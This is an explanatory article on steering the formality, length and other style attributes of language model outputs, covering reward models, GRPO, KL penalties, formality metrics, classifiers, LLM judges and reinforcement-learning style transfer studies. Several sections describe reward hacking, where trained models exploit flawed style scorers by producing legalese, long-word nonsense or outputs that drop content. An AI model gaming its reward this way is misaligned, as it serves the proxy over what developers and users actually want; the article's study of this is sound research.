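# Controlling formality, length and other style attributes in language model outputs

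## What style control is and how a reward changes a model's style

Style control is the practice of adjusting how a language model writes separately from what it says. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers and users are often satisfied with the content of the output but want it to be more formal, warmer or shorter. One way to achieve this is to score each output for the desired style and train the model to produce outputs that score higher.

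### Style and content

A style attribute is a property of how a text is written, such as its formality, warmth or length. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) distinguishes content, which is what someone conveys, from style, which is how they convey it. Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop about returns. A formal answer might be "Customers may return unworn items within thirty days of purchase, provided that they present the receipt." An informal one might be "Sure, just bring it back within thirty days. Don't wear it, and hang onto the receipt!" An answer half as long as the formal one might be "Return it unworn within thirty days, with receipt." All three state the same three conditions, so they differ only in style. "You can return it within thirty days" is shorter still, but it changes the content because it omits two of the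 conditions.

Style and content are often harder to separate than this. Troiano and colleagues decline to define style in general, and most researchers rely on their data to define it. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, treats a style as whatever attribute the labels in a dataset mark, so "formal" means roughly what the annotators called formal. It also counts sentiment as a style attribute, although "the soup was superb" and "the soup was foul" make different claims. Even a textbook example can mix style with content. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, but the warm reply also gives different advice. It suggests one practice run instead of several, and choosing the one or two points that the audience should remember.

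Style control covers two tasks. The first is restyling, which researchers call text style transfer, and it rewrites an existing text in a different style. Troiano and colleagues describe this task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original t and the desired attribute s. A good result shows the new attribute, keeps the content and reads as if a person wrote it. The second task, styled generation, starts from a prompt alone and constrains only the style of the output.

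The difference affects scoring because restyling starts from an original, so a program can at least try to measure content preservation, the degree to which the new text keeps the old meaning. Someone who asks a chatbot for a formal answer supplies no original, so a loss of accuracy is harder to notice. Even with an original, restyling is not easy. Troiano and colleagues surveyed work up to September 2021, before today's models. In that work, systems that kept the meaning mostly made only small changes of style, and bolder changes tended to make the text harder to read.

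Troiano and colleagues list several uses for style control: chatbots that sound empathetic or adapt their tone to the user, systems that simplify technical articles for lay readers, and help for people reading in a second language. Model developers also have a commercial reason to control style. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models ranked very high on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers side by side, and Lambert attributes this to their style, which was more succinct and clever than other models' at the time.

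### How training changes the way a model writes

Most of a model's style comes from training that follows pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. After pretraining alone, a model only continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

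The first step of that later training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each token of those answers. The model also learns to imitate their style, so formal answers teach it to write more formally. The limitation is that a person or another model has to write the examples.

Developers next train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. It learns from people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If one answer's number is higher by 1, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. For style control, the number can also come from a classifier or a word count, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

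The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the scorer rates them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given text token by token, while reinforcement learning scores whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid. This is convenient for training style, because nobody has to write formal example answers if the scorer can recognise formality.

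A common algorithm for this step is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers get formality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Training makes the first answer more likely because its advantage is positive, and the last two less likely because theirs are negative. The second answer contributes nothing to the update because its advantage is zero. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

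Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the most formal answer in the group also contains a wrong date, the update makes both the formal phrasing and the wrong date more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in score. If four answers score 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92, the top answer gets an advantage of about 1.4, nearly as large as in the first example, even though the gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the classifier. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

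### Proxy rewards and the KL penalty

A formality score is a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. They probably want text that is formal in the way a good letter is, and still correct and useful. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

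Maximising reward alone causes a problem even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A model rewarded only for formality would then produce its one most formal sentence every time, which would make it useless.

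The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The training program takes an answer the model has just written and computes its log-probability under the current model and under a frozen copy of the starting model. The difference, averaged over many answers, estimates the divergence. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number that the developers choose. This discourages the model from favouring answers that the starting model would almost never have written. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a penalty. However, Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work on long reasoning drops it as needlessly conservative.

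With the penalty in place, the best possible model has an exact formula:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides each product by the total to make the probabilities sum to one again. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. It writes the objective as a sum over all possible texts, requires the probabilities to sum to one, differentiates with respect to the probability of one text, and sets the result to zero. The new log-probability then equals the old log-probability plus reward/β plus a constant. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes's rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

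Suppose a model writes formally 30% of the time, and formal text scores 1 while informal text scores 0. With β at 0.5, formal text gets a weight of 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and informal text keeps its weight of 0.7. The formal share rises to 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the formal share exceeds 99.9%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. A yes-or-no formality score rewards all formal texts equally, so in theory the model keeps the full variety of formal writing it had before training.

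Real models may not reach the distribution the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Dymetman tested what happens when it cannot, on a toy problem with 27 possible three-symbol sequences. The reward was 1 when the first and last symbols matched, as they do in nine of the sequences, and the starting model satisfied this about 35% of the time. The trained model could choose each symbol based only on the one before it. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and with β at 0.1 it put about the same share on one. The problem is tiny, but it shows that strong optimisation can narrow a model's range of outputs even when the formula implies that it will not.

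### How hard the reward pushes, and what it magnifies

The effect of β depends as much on the scale of the score as on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that to reach a share of 90%, β has to be about 0.23 if the starting model produces the wanted kind of text 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it does so half the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. So a β copied from another training run, with a different model and a different score, may produce far stronger or weaker optimisation than it did there.

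Developers sometimes train a model in several rounds, using the result of each round as the starting model for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same target distribution as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at 0.5 would therefore be equivalent to one round at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's score behaved as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a single round at low β, so the path that training takes seems to matter as well as the target.

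So far the example has assumed a score that is right about every text. Suppose instead that a style classifier gives plain formal answers 0.8 and gives answers full of "hereby" and "aforementioned" 1.0, although readers find the second kind worse. Informal answers still get 0. Before training, this legalese makes up 1% of the output. Applying the formula gives these shares:

| β | Informal | Plain formal | Legalese |
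| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The classifier's error is the same size in every row, but its effect on the odds grows as β shrinks. As GX-Chen and colleagues put it, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. An error of 0.2 multiplies the odds of legalese against plain formal text by about 1.5 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.02. Strong optimisation magnifies the part of the score that tracks formality and the part that is a mistake alike, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

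The plain formal column also rises before it falls. Lambert describes over-optimisation the same way, writing that pushing on the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". The fall can't be seen in the average formality score, which keeps rising all the way down the table. A larger β limits the damage, but it also limits the wanted change. At β = 0.5 the legalese stays at 3%, but almost a third of the answers are still informal.

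## Turning formality and other styles into a score

A style score depends on how the style is defined, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of formality. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, note that some researchers define formal language by the situation, for example by how much knowledge the speakers share, while others define it by the absence of features such as slang and poor grammar. The definition matters because training a model on a score moves its outputs towards whatever the score measures.

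### What linguists mean by formality

The best-known formula for formality comes from Heylighen and Dewaele's *Formality of Language* (1999). They distinguish surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention, from deep formality, which means wording a message so that people who don't know the context can still understand it exactly. "I'll see him tomorrow" is informal in the deep sense because the reader has to know who is speaking, about whom and on what day. Their formal version is "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999".

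Heylighen and Dewaele expect formal language and precision to go together most of the time, but they describe an exception: a politician who uses formal language to seem precise while hiding the details of a policy. A score based only on wording would probably rate this politician as highly as someone who really is precise.

Their formula counts parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles mostly keep their meaning from one situation to the next. Pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections tend to depend on the context: "she" could be anyone, and the tense of a verb ties it to the moment of speaking. With each term as a percentage of all the words in the text, the score is

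F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

In Dutch, speech averages 42, novels score 52 and newspapers 68, which is the order most people would expect.

One of the paper's examples rewords "They destroyed a building" as "The destruction of a building". The original has one pronoun, one verb, one article and one noun, each 25% of the words, so F is 50. The reworded phrase has two articles, two nouns and a preposition, so F is 100. Heylighen and Dewaele also call the passive "A building was destroyed" more formal than the original, but its score is still 50 if "was" and "destroyed" both count as verbs. F is normally this erratic for short texts. The documentation of *formality*, a package that computes F, quotes a 2002 warning from Heylighen and Dewaele that a sample probably needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable.

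### Ratings and rewritten sentences

Pavlick and Tetreault asked people to rate formality rather than defining it precisely. They took sentences from news, blogs, emails and Yahoo Answers, and five people rated each one from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), given only a brief description of formal language. Each sentence's score was the average of its ratings.

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.83 for emails and 0.79 for Yahoo Answers, but only 0.39 for news, probably partly because news sentences differ less in formality, so raters have fewer differences to agree on. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. One sentence opens with "Governor, if this was intentionally done" and ends by telling the culprit to go to hell. Its ratings ranged from −3 to 3, but their average of −0.6 makes it look only slightly informal.

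Formality in these ratings differs from politeness. When Pavlick and Tetreault scored the formality of posts that other people had rated for politeness, the correlation between the two was only 0.14, and some of the formal posts they found online were insults. A developer who wants polite answers would need a different score.

Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC) pairs informal sentences with more formal versions of the same content, which ratings don't provide. To build it, Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, used a classifier to find informal sentences about entertainment and relationships, then paid crowd workers to rewrite them more formally. The corpus has about 110,000 pairs, such as "Gotta see both sides of the story" and "You have to consider both sides of the story."

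In a sample of the rewrites, 47% involved a paraphrase, 46% a change of capitalisation and 40% a change of punctuation. Many of the edits tidied the text more than they made it formal. On the −3 to 3 scale, raters gave the informal originals in a test set an average of −1.23 and the formal rewrites 0.38. The average "formal" sentence in GYAFC is therefore closer to neutral (0) than to somewhat formal (1).

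### Classifiers

A style classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a number to a text. Pavlick and Tetreault built one that scores a single sentence using features such as its words, punctuation, capital letters and grammatical structure. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict the average human rating of the sentence's formality.

Newer classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model and return the probability that a text is formal. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) used a classifier built on the RoBERTa model. It was trained on GYAFC and a set of formality ratings, and was about 91% accurate on its benchmark. The probability reflects how likely a text is to belong with the examples labelled formal, not how formal it is, so a polite email and an international treaty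 could both score 0.99.

Classifiers typically make errors on text unlike their training data. Pavlick and Tetreault measured this with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On Yahoo Answers, a classifier trained on news scored 0.23 lower than one trained on Yahoo Answers. Even a change of topic can lower the correlation. Rao and Tetreault trained the same kind of classifier on general Yahoo Answers sentences, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.68 on general sentences but 0.39 on sentences about entertainment. After they collected 5,000 new ratings for entertainment and retrained the classifier, the correlation on that topic rose to 0.56.

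### Formulas

A formula needs no training data. Readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is to read, often stand in for formality because formal writing tends to have longer words and sentences. The Flesch–Kincaid formula takes counts of words, sentences and syllables and returns a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formal answer from the clothing shop, "Customers may return unworn items within thirty days of purchase, provided that they present the receipt," is one sentence with 16 words and 28 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 1.75 − 15.59, or about 11.3. The informal answer, "Sure, just bring it back within thirty days. Don't wear it, and hang onto the receipt!", also has 16 words, but in two sentences and with 20 syllables, so its grade is about 2.3.

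The formula gets this pair right, but it is easy to raise a text's grade without making the text more formal. Replacing the full stop in the informal answer with a comma raises its grade to 5.4, and "Absolutely incredible refrigerator!!!" gets a grade of about 37. A real difference in formality can also leave the grade unchanged if it doesn't affect the counts. One of Pavlick and Tetreault's raters changed "i do not like walmart" to "I do not like Walmart", and both versions have the same grade.

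Pavlick and Tetreault tested several scorers against the human ratings, with these Spearman correlations:

| Scorer | Yahoo Answers | Blogs | Emails | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, from parts of speech | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Heylighen and Dewaele designed F for whole genres, so its poor results on single sentences aren't surprising. Sentence length alone does better than F in every column, which is more worrying. Longer sentences tend to get higher formality ratings, so training a model on a formality score may also make its sentences longer.

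The gap between the formula and the classifier is wider when the content stays the same. Pavlick and Tetreault had people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences more formally, then tested whether each scorer could pick out the rewrite. The Flesch–Kincaid grade was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the classifier was right 88% of the time. This suggests that much of the formula's success on ordinary sentences comes from differences in topic, since people use longer words to discuss serious subjects. The rewriting test is more relevant to style control, where the content is supposed to stay fixed.

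### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model given a text and instructions for scoring it. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, gave GPT-4o definitions of formal, casual and informal writing and asked it to answer 1 if a sentence was formal and 0 if not. The main advantage of a judge over a classifier is flexibility. With a different prompt, a judge could give a score from 1 to 10, or score a style for which no labelled data exist.

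A judge typically errs by applying a definition that the developers didn't quite mean. Yu and colleagues define formal writing by its use of hedging phrases such as "it appears that", passives, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives). "The shop closes at six" has none of these, so it is not formal by this definition, although it would look normal in a formal letter. Developers can check a judge against human raters, as Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein did in *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) for a model that labelled words as slang or literal in English, Hebrew and Russian sentences.

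To choose an evaluator, Yu and colleagues compared a judge with two existing classifiers. They used sentences from Pavlick and Tetreault's data with an average rating above 2.5 or below −2.5, which nearly all the raters must have found very formal or very informal. The figures are the shares of sentences that each evaluator got right:

| Evaluator | Formal sentences | Informal sentences | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
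| English-only classifier | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Multilingual classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.980 |

The multilingual classifier labelled every sentence formal and scored 0.175, so only about 17.5% of the test sentences were formal. A program that labelled everything informal would have scored 0.825, which makes the English-only classifier's 0.912 less impressive than it looks. The judge did best, but these were the easiest sentences in the dataset, and the comparison doesn't measure how well it handles the middle of the scale, where most writing falls.

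### What "formal" means in the training data

Yu and colleagues then used the judge to test GYAFC's labels. An existing classifier had accepted 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 sentences labelled formal. The judge applied the strict definition to a sample of 1,000 and accepted 9.8%. They conclude that "formal" in GYAFC means more formal than the original, and that the rewrites are often merely casual. A classifier trained on these labels would then give high scores to any text without slang or typing errors.

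The size of that contrast is doubtful. Yu and colleagues cite the same source for the classifier behind the 91.1% as for the multilingual classifier that labelled everything formal. If the two are the same, the 91.1% is very weak evidence that the labels are right. The 9.8% depends just as much on a strict definition. They say it follows Heylighen and Dewaele, but hedging fits poorly with a theory in which formal language is precise. Their example of a formal sentence is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." That is closer to the evasive politician than to "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999".

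I think the milder version of their conclusion still holds, because Rao and Tetreault's human average of 0.38 doesn't depend on any judge.

Yu and colleagues also built a replacement dataset, 3LF, with 1,500 sentences, each in informal, casual and formal versions. GPT-4o wrote the informal and formal versions from casual sentences, and people revised them. They tested how well GPT-4.1-nano turned informal sentences into formal ones after training on different datasets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.06 with GYAFC and 0.88 with 3LF. It was 0.83 with a comparison dataset in which GPT-4o rewrote informal sentences directly, without the casual step. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from more strongly formal examples, not from the intermediate level.

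GPT-4o both wrote the data and judged the results, using much the same definition of formality each time. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn this definition from a few thousand sentences, but it is weaker evidence that readers would find the output formal in the right way. The formal sentences in 3LF are also about 50% longer than the casual ones (80 characters against 53), so a classifier trained on them could learn to score longer sentences as more formal.

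### Models already write formally

How much formality needs adding depends on how a model writes without any instruction about style. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured this with six language components:

- words of Latin origin
- word length
- nominalisations
- passives
- phrases that cite a source, such as "according to"
- contractions, which count against formality

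Trhlik and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, to compare pairs of countries on questions such as which has the higher life expectancy or the "better vibes". The models wrote out their reasoning either with no setting or as part of a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog. The school essays were the most formal and the video scripts the least. With no setting, the writing resembled the news articles and school essays on every component, and contractions were five to ten times rarer than in the Reddit posts and video scripts. The researchers conclude that models write formally by default.

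The study covers only text about countries and has no human writing for comparison, so it shows that the models' default is near the formal end of their own range, but not that they write more formally than people do. Two other papers give evidence that they do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. All three differences raise F. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that contractions became 31% less frequent when models rewrote personal narratives. They became slightly more frequent in narratives that were already formal, so the models seem to move both informal and formal writing towards one fairly formal register.

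A higher formality score is therefore not always better. Patreucha (2026), in *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)*, proposes scoring the gap between a text's formality and the formality the situation calls for, with separate tolerances for too little and too much. Patreucha illustrates the index with Polish emails apologising for being late. The index is still preliminary and needs calibration, but matching the situation is closer to what most users want than being as formal as possible.

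### Why an accurate scorer can fail on optimised text

A scorer's accuracy is an average over the texts in a test set. Training a model to raise the score produces a different set of texts, and there are two reasons to expect the scorer to make more errors on them.

When a judge selects formal answers, the share of its selections that are mistakes depends on how common formal answers are, even if its accuracy on each kind of text stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts every formal text and wrongly accepts 2.4% of informal ones, as GPT-4o did in Yu and colleagues' comparison. If a model writes 1,000 answers and 300 are formal, the judge accepts those 300 and about 17 informal ones, so roughly 5% of the accepted answers are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 are formal, it accepts those 10 and about 24 informal ones, so about 70% are mistakes. A scorer is therefore least reliable when the style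 it rewards is rare in the model's output, which is also when developers have the most reason to train for that style.

The other reason is that cues which usually occur together in human writing may not occur together in a model's output. People who write long words and avoid contractions usually also write careful, complete sentences, so a scorer that checks only for long words can do well on human text. Once a model is rewarded for the score, it can learn to produce long words without writing careful sentences. Yu and colleagues list errors by GPT-4.1-nano that look like this. For example, it turned "or, what about blue and green?" into "Alternatively, what might be considered utilizing the colors blue and green?", which has a formal connective and a hedge but is barely grammatical.

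I know of no direct test in which people rated the formality of text optimised against a formality scorer. The nearest evidence is from Rao and Tetreault, who compared their retrained classifier with human ratings of machine-written rewrites. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.56 on ordinary sentences to 0.47 on informal-to-formal rewrites, but only to 0.55 on formal-to-informal ones.

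The average scores show a clearer problem, because the classifier missed most of the difference in formality between the human rewrites and those of one neural system. People gave them average scores of 0.38 and 0.02, while the classifier gave them 0.17 and 0.10. An automatic measure of fluency ranked another neural system above the human rewrites, although people ranked it below them.

None of these systems had been trained against the classifier, so optimising harder against it could well produce larger errors. When Rao and Tetreault's classifier lost agreement on new topics, they recovered much of it by collecting 5,000 new ratings. This fix is harder to apply during training, because the model's writing keeps changing and the new ratings soon cover text it no longer produces.

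## Training a model with a style score as its reward

A training program can use a style score as a reward, making outputs that score higher more likely. A style score alone is usually a poor reward, because a model can often make a text more formal by dropping whatever is hard to say formally. Most systems therefore also score how well each output keeps the content, and some score its fluency.

### The training loop

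Suppose the task is to rewrite informal sentences formally. One round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several versions of a sentence, drawing each word from its probabilities.
2. A classifier or formula scores how formal each version is.
3. Another program compares each version with the original and scores content preservation.
4. The training program combines the scores, usually by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding them up.
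5. The update makes versions with high totals more likely and versions with low totals less likely.

Each round of training starts from the model updated in the previous round. Unlike the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, the style score doesn't need to be differentiable, so even a syllable count can serve as the reward.

The third step needs an original text, which someone training a chatbot to answer formally doesn't have. Instead, they have to compare the output with a reference answer, ask a judge to rate its content, or rely on the KL penalty.

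### Separate rewards for style, meaning and fluency

An early system of this kind comes from Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*. They trained a small neural network on GYAFC's informal and formal sentences but ignored the pairing, so the network never learned which formal sentence was a rewrite of which informal one. Three programs scored its outputs:

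- The style score was a classifier's probability that the sentence was in the target style.
- The meaning score used word mover's distance, which measures how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, on a map where similar words are close together. A smaller distance gave a higher score.
- The fluency score was the average log-probability of the words under a language model trained on the target style.

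The total was

score = 1.0 × style + 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 × fluency

Gong and colleagues chose these weights by rule of thumb. The weights don't show how much each part matters, because the scores have different ranges. The style score can only vary between 0 and 1, while a log-probability has no lower limit. Doubling every word's probability adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, to the total, as much as raising the classifier's probability from 0.50 to 0.85.

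Training the classifier once, in advance, didn't work well because the network maximised the style score without producing sentences in the target style. Gong and colleagues therefore kept retraining the classifier, with human sentences in the target style as positive examples and the network's latest outputs as negative ones. This keeps the classifier up to date with the network's current output and needs no new human ratings. The drawback is that the classifier learns to separate human from machine writing, since even a properly formal output is used as a negative example.

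When the network rewrote informal sentences formally, a separate classifier accepted 60% of the results as formal, against 56% and 44% for two earlier systems. When it rewrote formal sentences informally, the classifier accepted 98% as informal, possibly because there are more ways to be informal, such as writing "u" for "you". Human raters judged 83% of the formal rewrites successful, but their test was easier to pass because they only chose the more formal sentence from each pair of original and rewrite. A rewrite could pass by being slightly less informal than the original.

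Raters also gave these rewrites 4.96 out of 6 for content, but a later comparison was much less favourable. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) asked crowd workers to rate the outputs of eight systems. The system from Gong and colleagues got 1.75 out of 5 for content on GYAFC, and only 6% of its outputs scored at least 4 on style, content and fluency together. One of the eight systems was the researchers' own, so they had an interest in the result, but Gong and colleagues' system also had the second-lowest word overlap with human rewrites.

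Some of the difference may come from how each system assigns credit to individual words. The scorers only work on complete sentences, so to score a word in an unfinished sentence, Gong and colleagues had the network complete the sentence several times and averaged the scores. Upadhyay and colleagues instead scored each word. Words that strongly influenced the classifier's decision received the style reward, and the others received a content reward for matching the original. Both methods started from the same model, which succeeded on 13% of GYAFC sentences. Averaging raised the success rate to 17%, and word-by-word rewards raised it to 40%. The second method also stopped penalising style words for differing from the original, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

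A classifier can also overrate a model. An automatic classifier accepted 98.9% of their best system's outputs as having the right style, but only 86.4% of the human rewrites, although human raters preferred the style of the human rewrites (4.65 against 4.32 out of 5). In one example, the system turned "well that is just the way it is I guess" into "that is just the way it is, i would advise". The classifier used for the reward ignores capital letters, so it could not penalise the lower-case "i", even though changing capitalisation was one of the most common edits in the human rewrites.

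### Classifier confidence and word overlap

Later systems started from pretrained language models, which already write fluently. Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021), in *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, used two such models, GPT-2 and BART, and unlike Gong and colleagues they trained on GYAFC's sentence pairs. They combined ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs with two rewards. The style reward was

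style reward = p(target style) − p(original style)

With only two styles, the reward equals 2p − 1, where p is the classifier's probability for the target style. An output with p = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.8, and one with p = 0.5 gets 0.

The content reward used BLEU, which measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a human reference rewrite. The training program compared a sampled output with the output the model gives when it always picks the most probable word:

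content reward = 0.2 × (BLEU of the sample − BLEU of the most probable output)

A sample therefore earns a positive reward only if it is closer to the reference than the model's default answer. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which is the correct sign for a loss.)

The table shows the results for the smaller BART model trained on all the training data, averaged over both directions of rewriting. The two domains are entertainment and music (E&M) and family and relationships (F&R).

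| Rewards | Style accuracy, E&M | BLEU, E&M | Style accuracy, F&R | BLEU, F&R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.784 | 0.578 | 0.801 | 0.600 |
| Style | 0.841 | 0.571 | 0.874 | 0.601 |
| BLEU | 0.777 | 0.576 | 0.798 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.859 | 0.577 | 0.882 | 0.595 |

The style reward raised style accuracy by six or seven points, while the BLEU reward on its own had almost no effect. Pretraining seems to have contributed most to preserving content. With a tenth of the sentence pairs, BART reached a BLEU of 0.547 on entertainment and music, compared with 0.403 for a network trained from scratch on all of them.

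The gains in style are less certain than they appear in the table, because Lai and colleagues measured accuracy with the same kind of classifier that supplied the reward and had no human ratings. On entertainment and music, GPT-2 with both rewards reached an accuracy of 92.3%, while the human references reached only 87.0%. Since the model scored higher than the human references, it has probably learned some of the classifier's quirks.

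One example shows how little the content reward can matter. The original sentence was "I suggest avoiding hot dogs, and not watching this movie with your little sister." BART's informal version was "avoid hot dogs and not watch this movie with your little sister", and GPT-2's was "don't watch this movie with your little sister", which omits the advice about hot dogs. The classifier scored BART's version 0.925 for informality and GPT-2's 1.000. Their BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 0.610 for BART and 0.599 for GPT-2.

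If one model had sampled both versions, omitting half the advice would have lowered the content reward by 0.2 × 0.011, or about 0.002. The extra informality would have added 0.15 to the reward.

### Rewards from fixed rules

A rule-based reward uses a formula or a check instead of a classifier. Jain, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Controllable Text Formalization*, used the Flesch–Kincaid grade to measure formality. They had 14,432 informal sentences and no formal ones, so they could not have trained a formality classifier on their data.

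Their training alternated between two phases. In the first, a program made up to 100 variants of each output by swapping words for synonyms, then scored every variant:

score = 0.6 × fluency + 0.2 × similarity to the original + 0.2 × readability grade

In the second phase, the model trained on the best variants as if they were correct answers. The score was used to select training examples, whereas GRPO would use it directly as a reward. A weakness of both methods is that the model learns whatever scores well.

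In this case the score favoured long words. For the input "the first sync after upgrading will be slow", the system's most formal version was "the first synchronise afterward upgrading will be laggard". The Flesch–Kincaid grade rises from about 3.8 to 9.7 because the output has 15 syllables in eight words, while the input has 11 in eight. In a sentence about a mother who had left her child in a hospital and "later got custody", the system wrote that she "resultant got detention". "Detention" is a synonym of "custody" in a different sense, and neither the similarity score nor the fluency score prevented the mistake.

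Jain and colleagues asked three language experts to rank the system's medium and high outputs for 30 sentences by readability, and the experts agreed with the intended order 80% of the time. The researchers didn't ask them whether the sentences were formal or made sense.

Rules can also come from word lists. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, sorted texts into levels of reading difficulty and found the 1,000 most characteristic words of each level. These include "big" and "hurt" for elementary school, and "subsequently" and "furthermore" for college. The reward is high when an output's vocabulary is more similar to the target level's than to the other levels'. The comparison ignores word order, so adding "furthermore" to an unrelated sentence could raise the reward.

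A format check gives a reward only if the output has a required form. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) required every story to finish with the line "THE END". A language-consistency reward could be the share of an answer's words that are in the requested language. This would discourage a model from switching languages halfway through, but it would also penalise a legitimate French quotation in an English text.

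The table compares these rules with a classifier.

| Reward | What developers need | What can score well by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readability grade | A way to count syllables | Nonsense with long words |
| Word list | Sample texts for each style | Typical words in the wrong places |
| Format check | An exact requirement | A bad text in the right format |
| Language consistency | A program that identifies languages | An awkward text in the right language |
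| Style classifier | Labelled texts and a trained model | Text with the right surface features that is unlike the training data |

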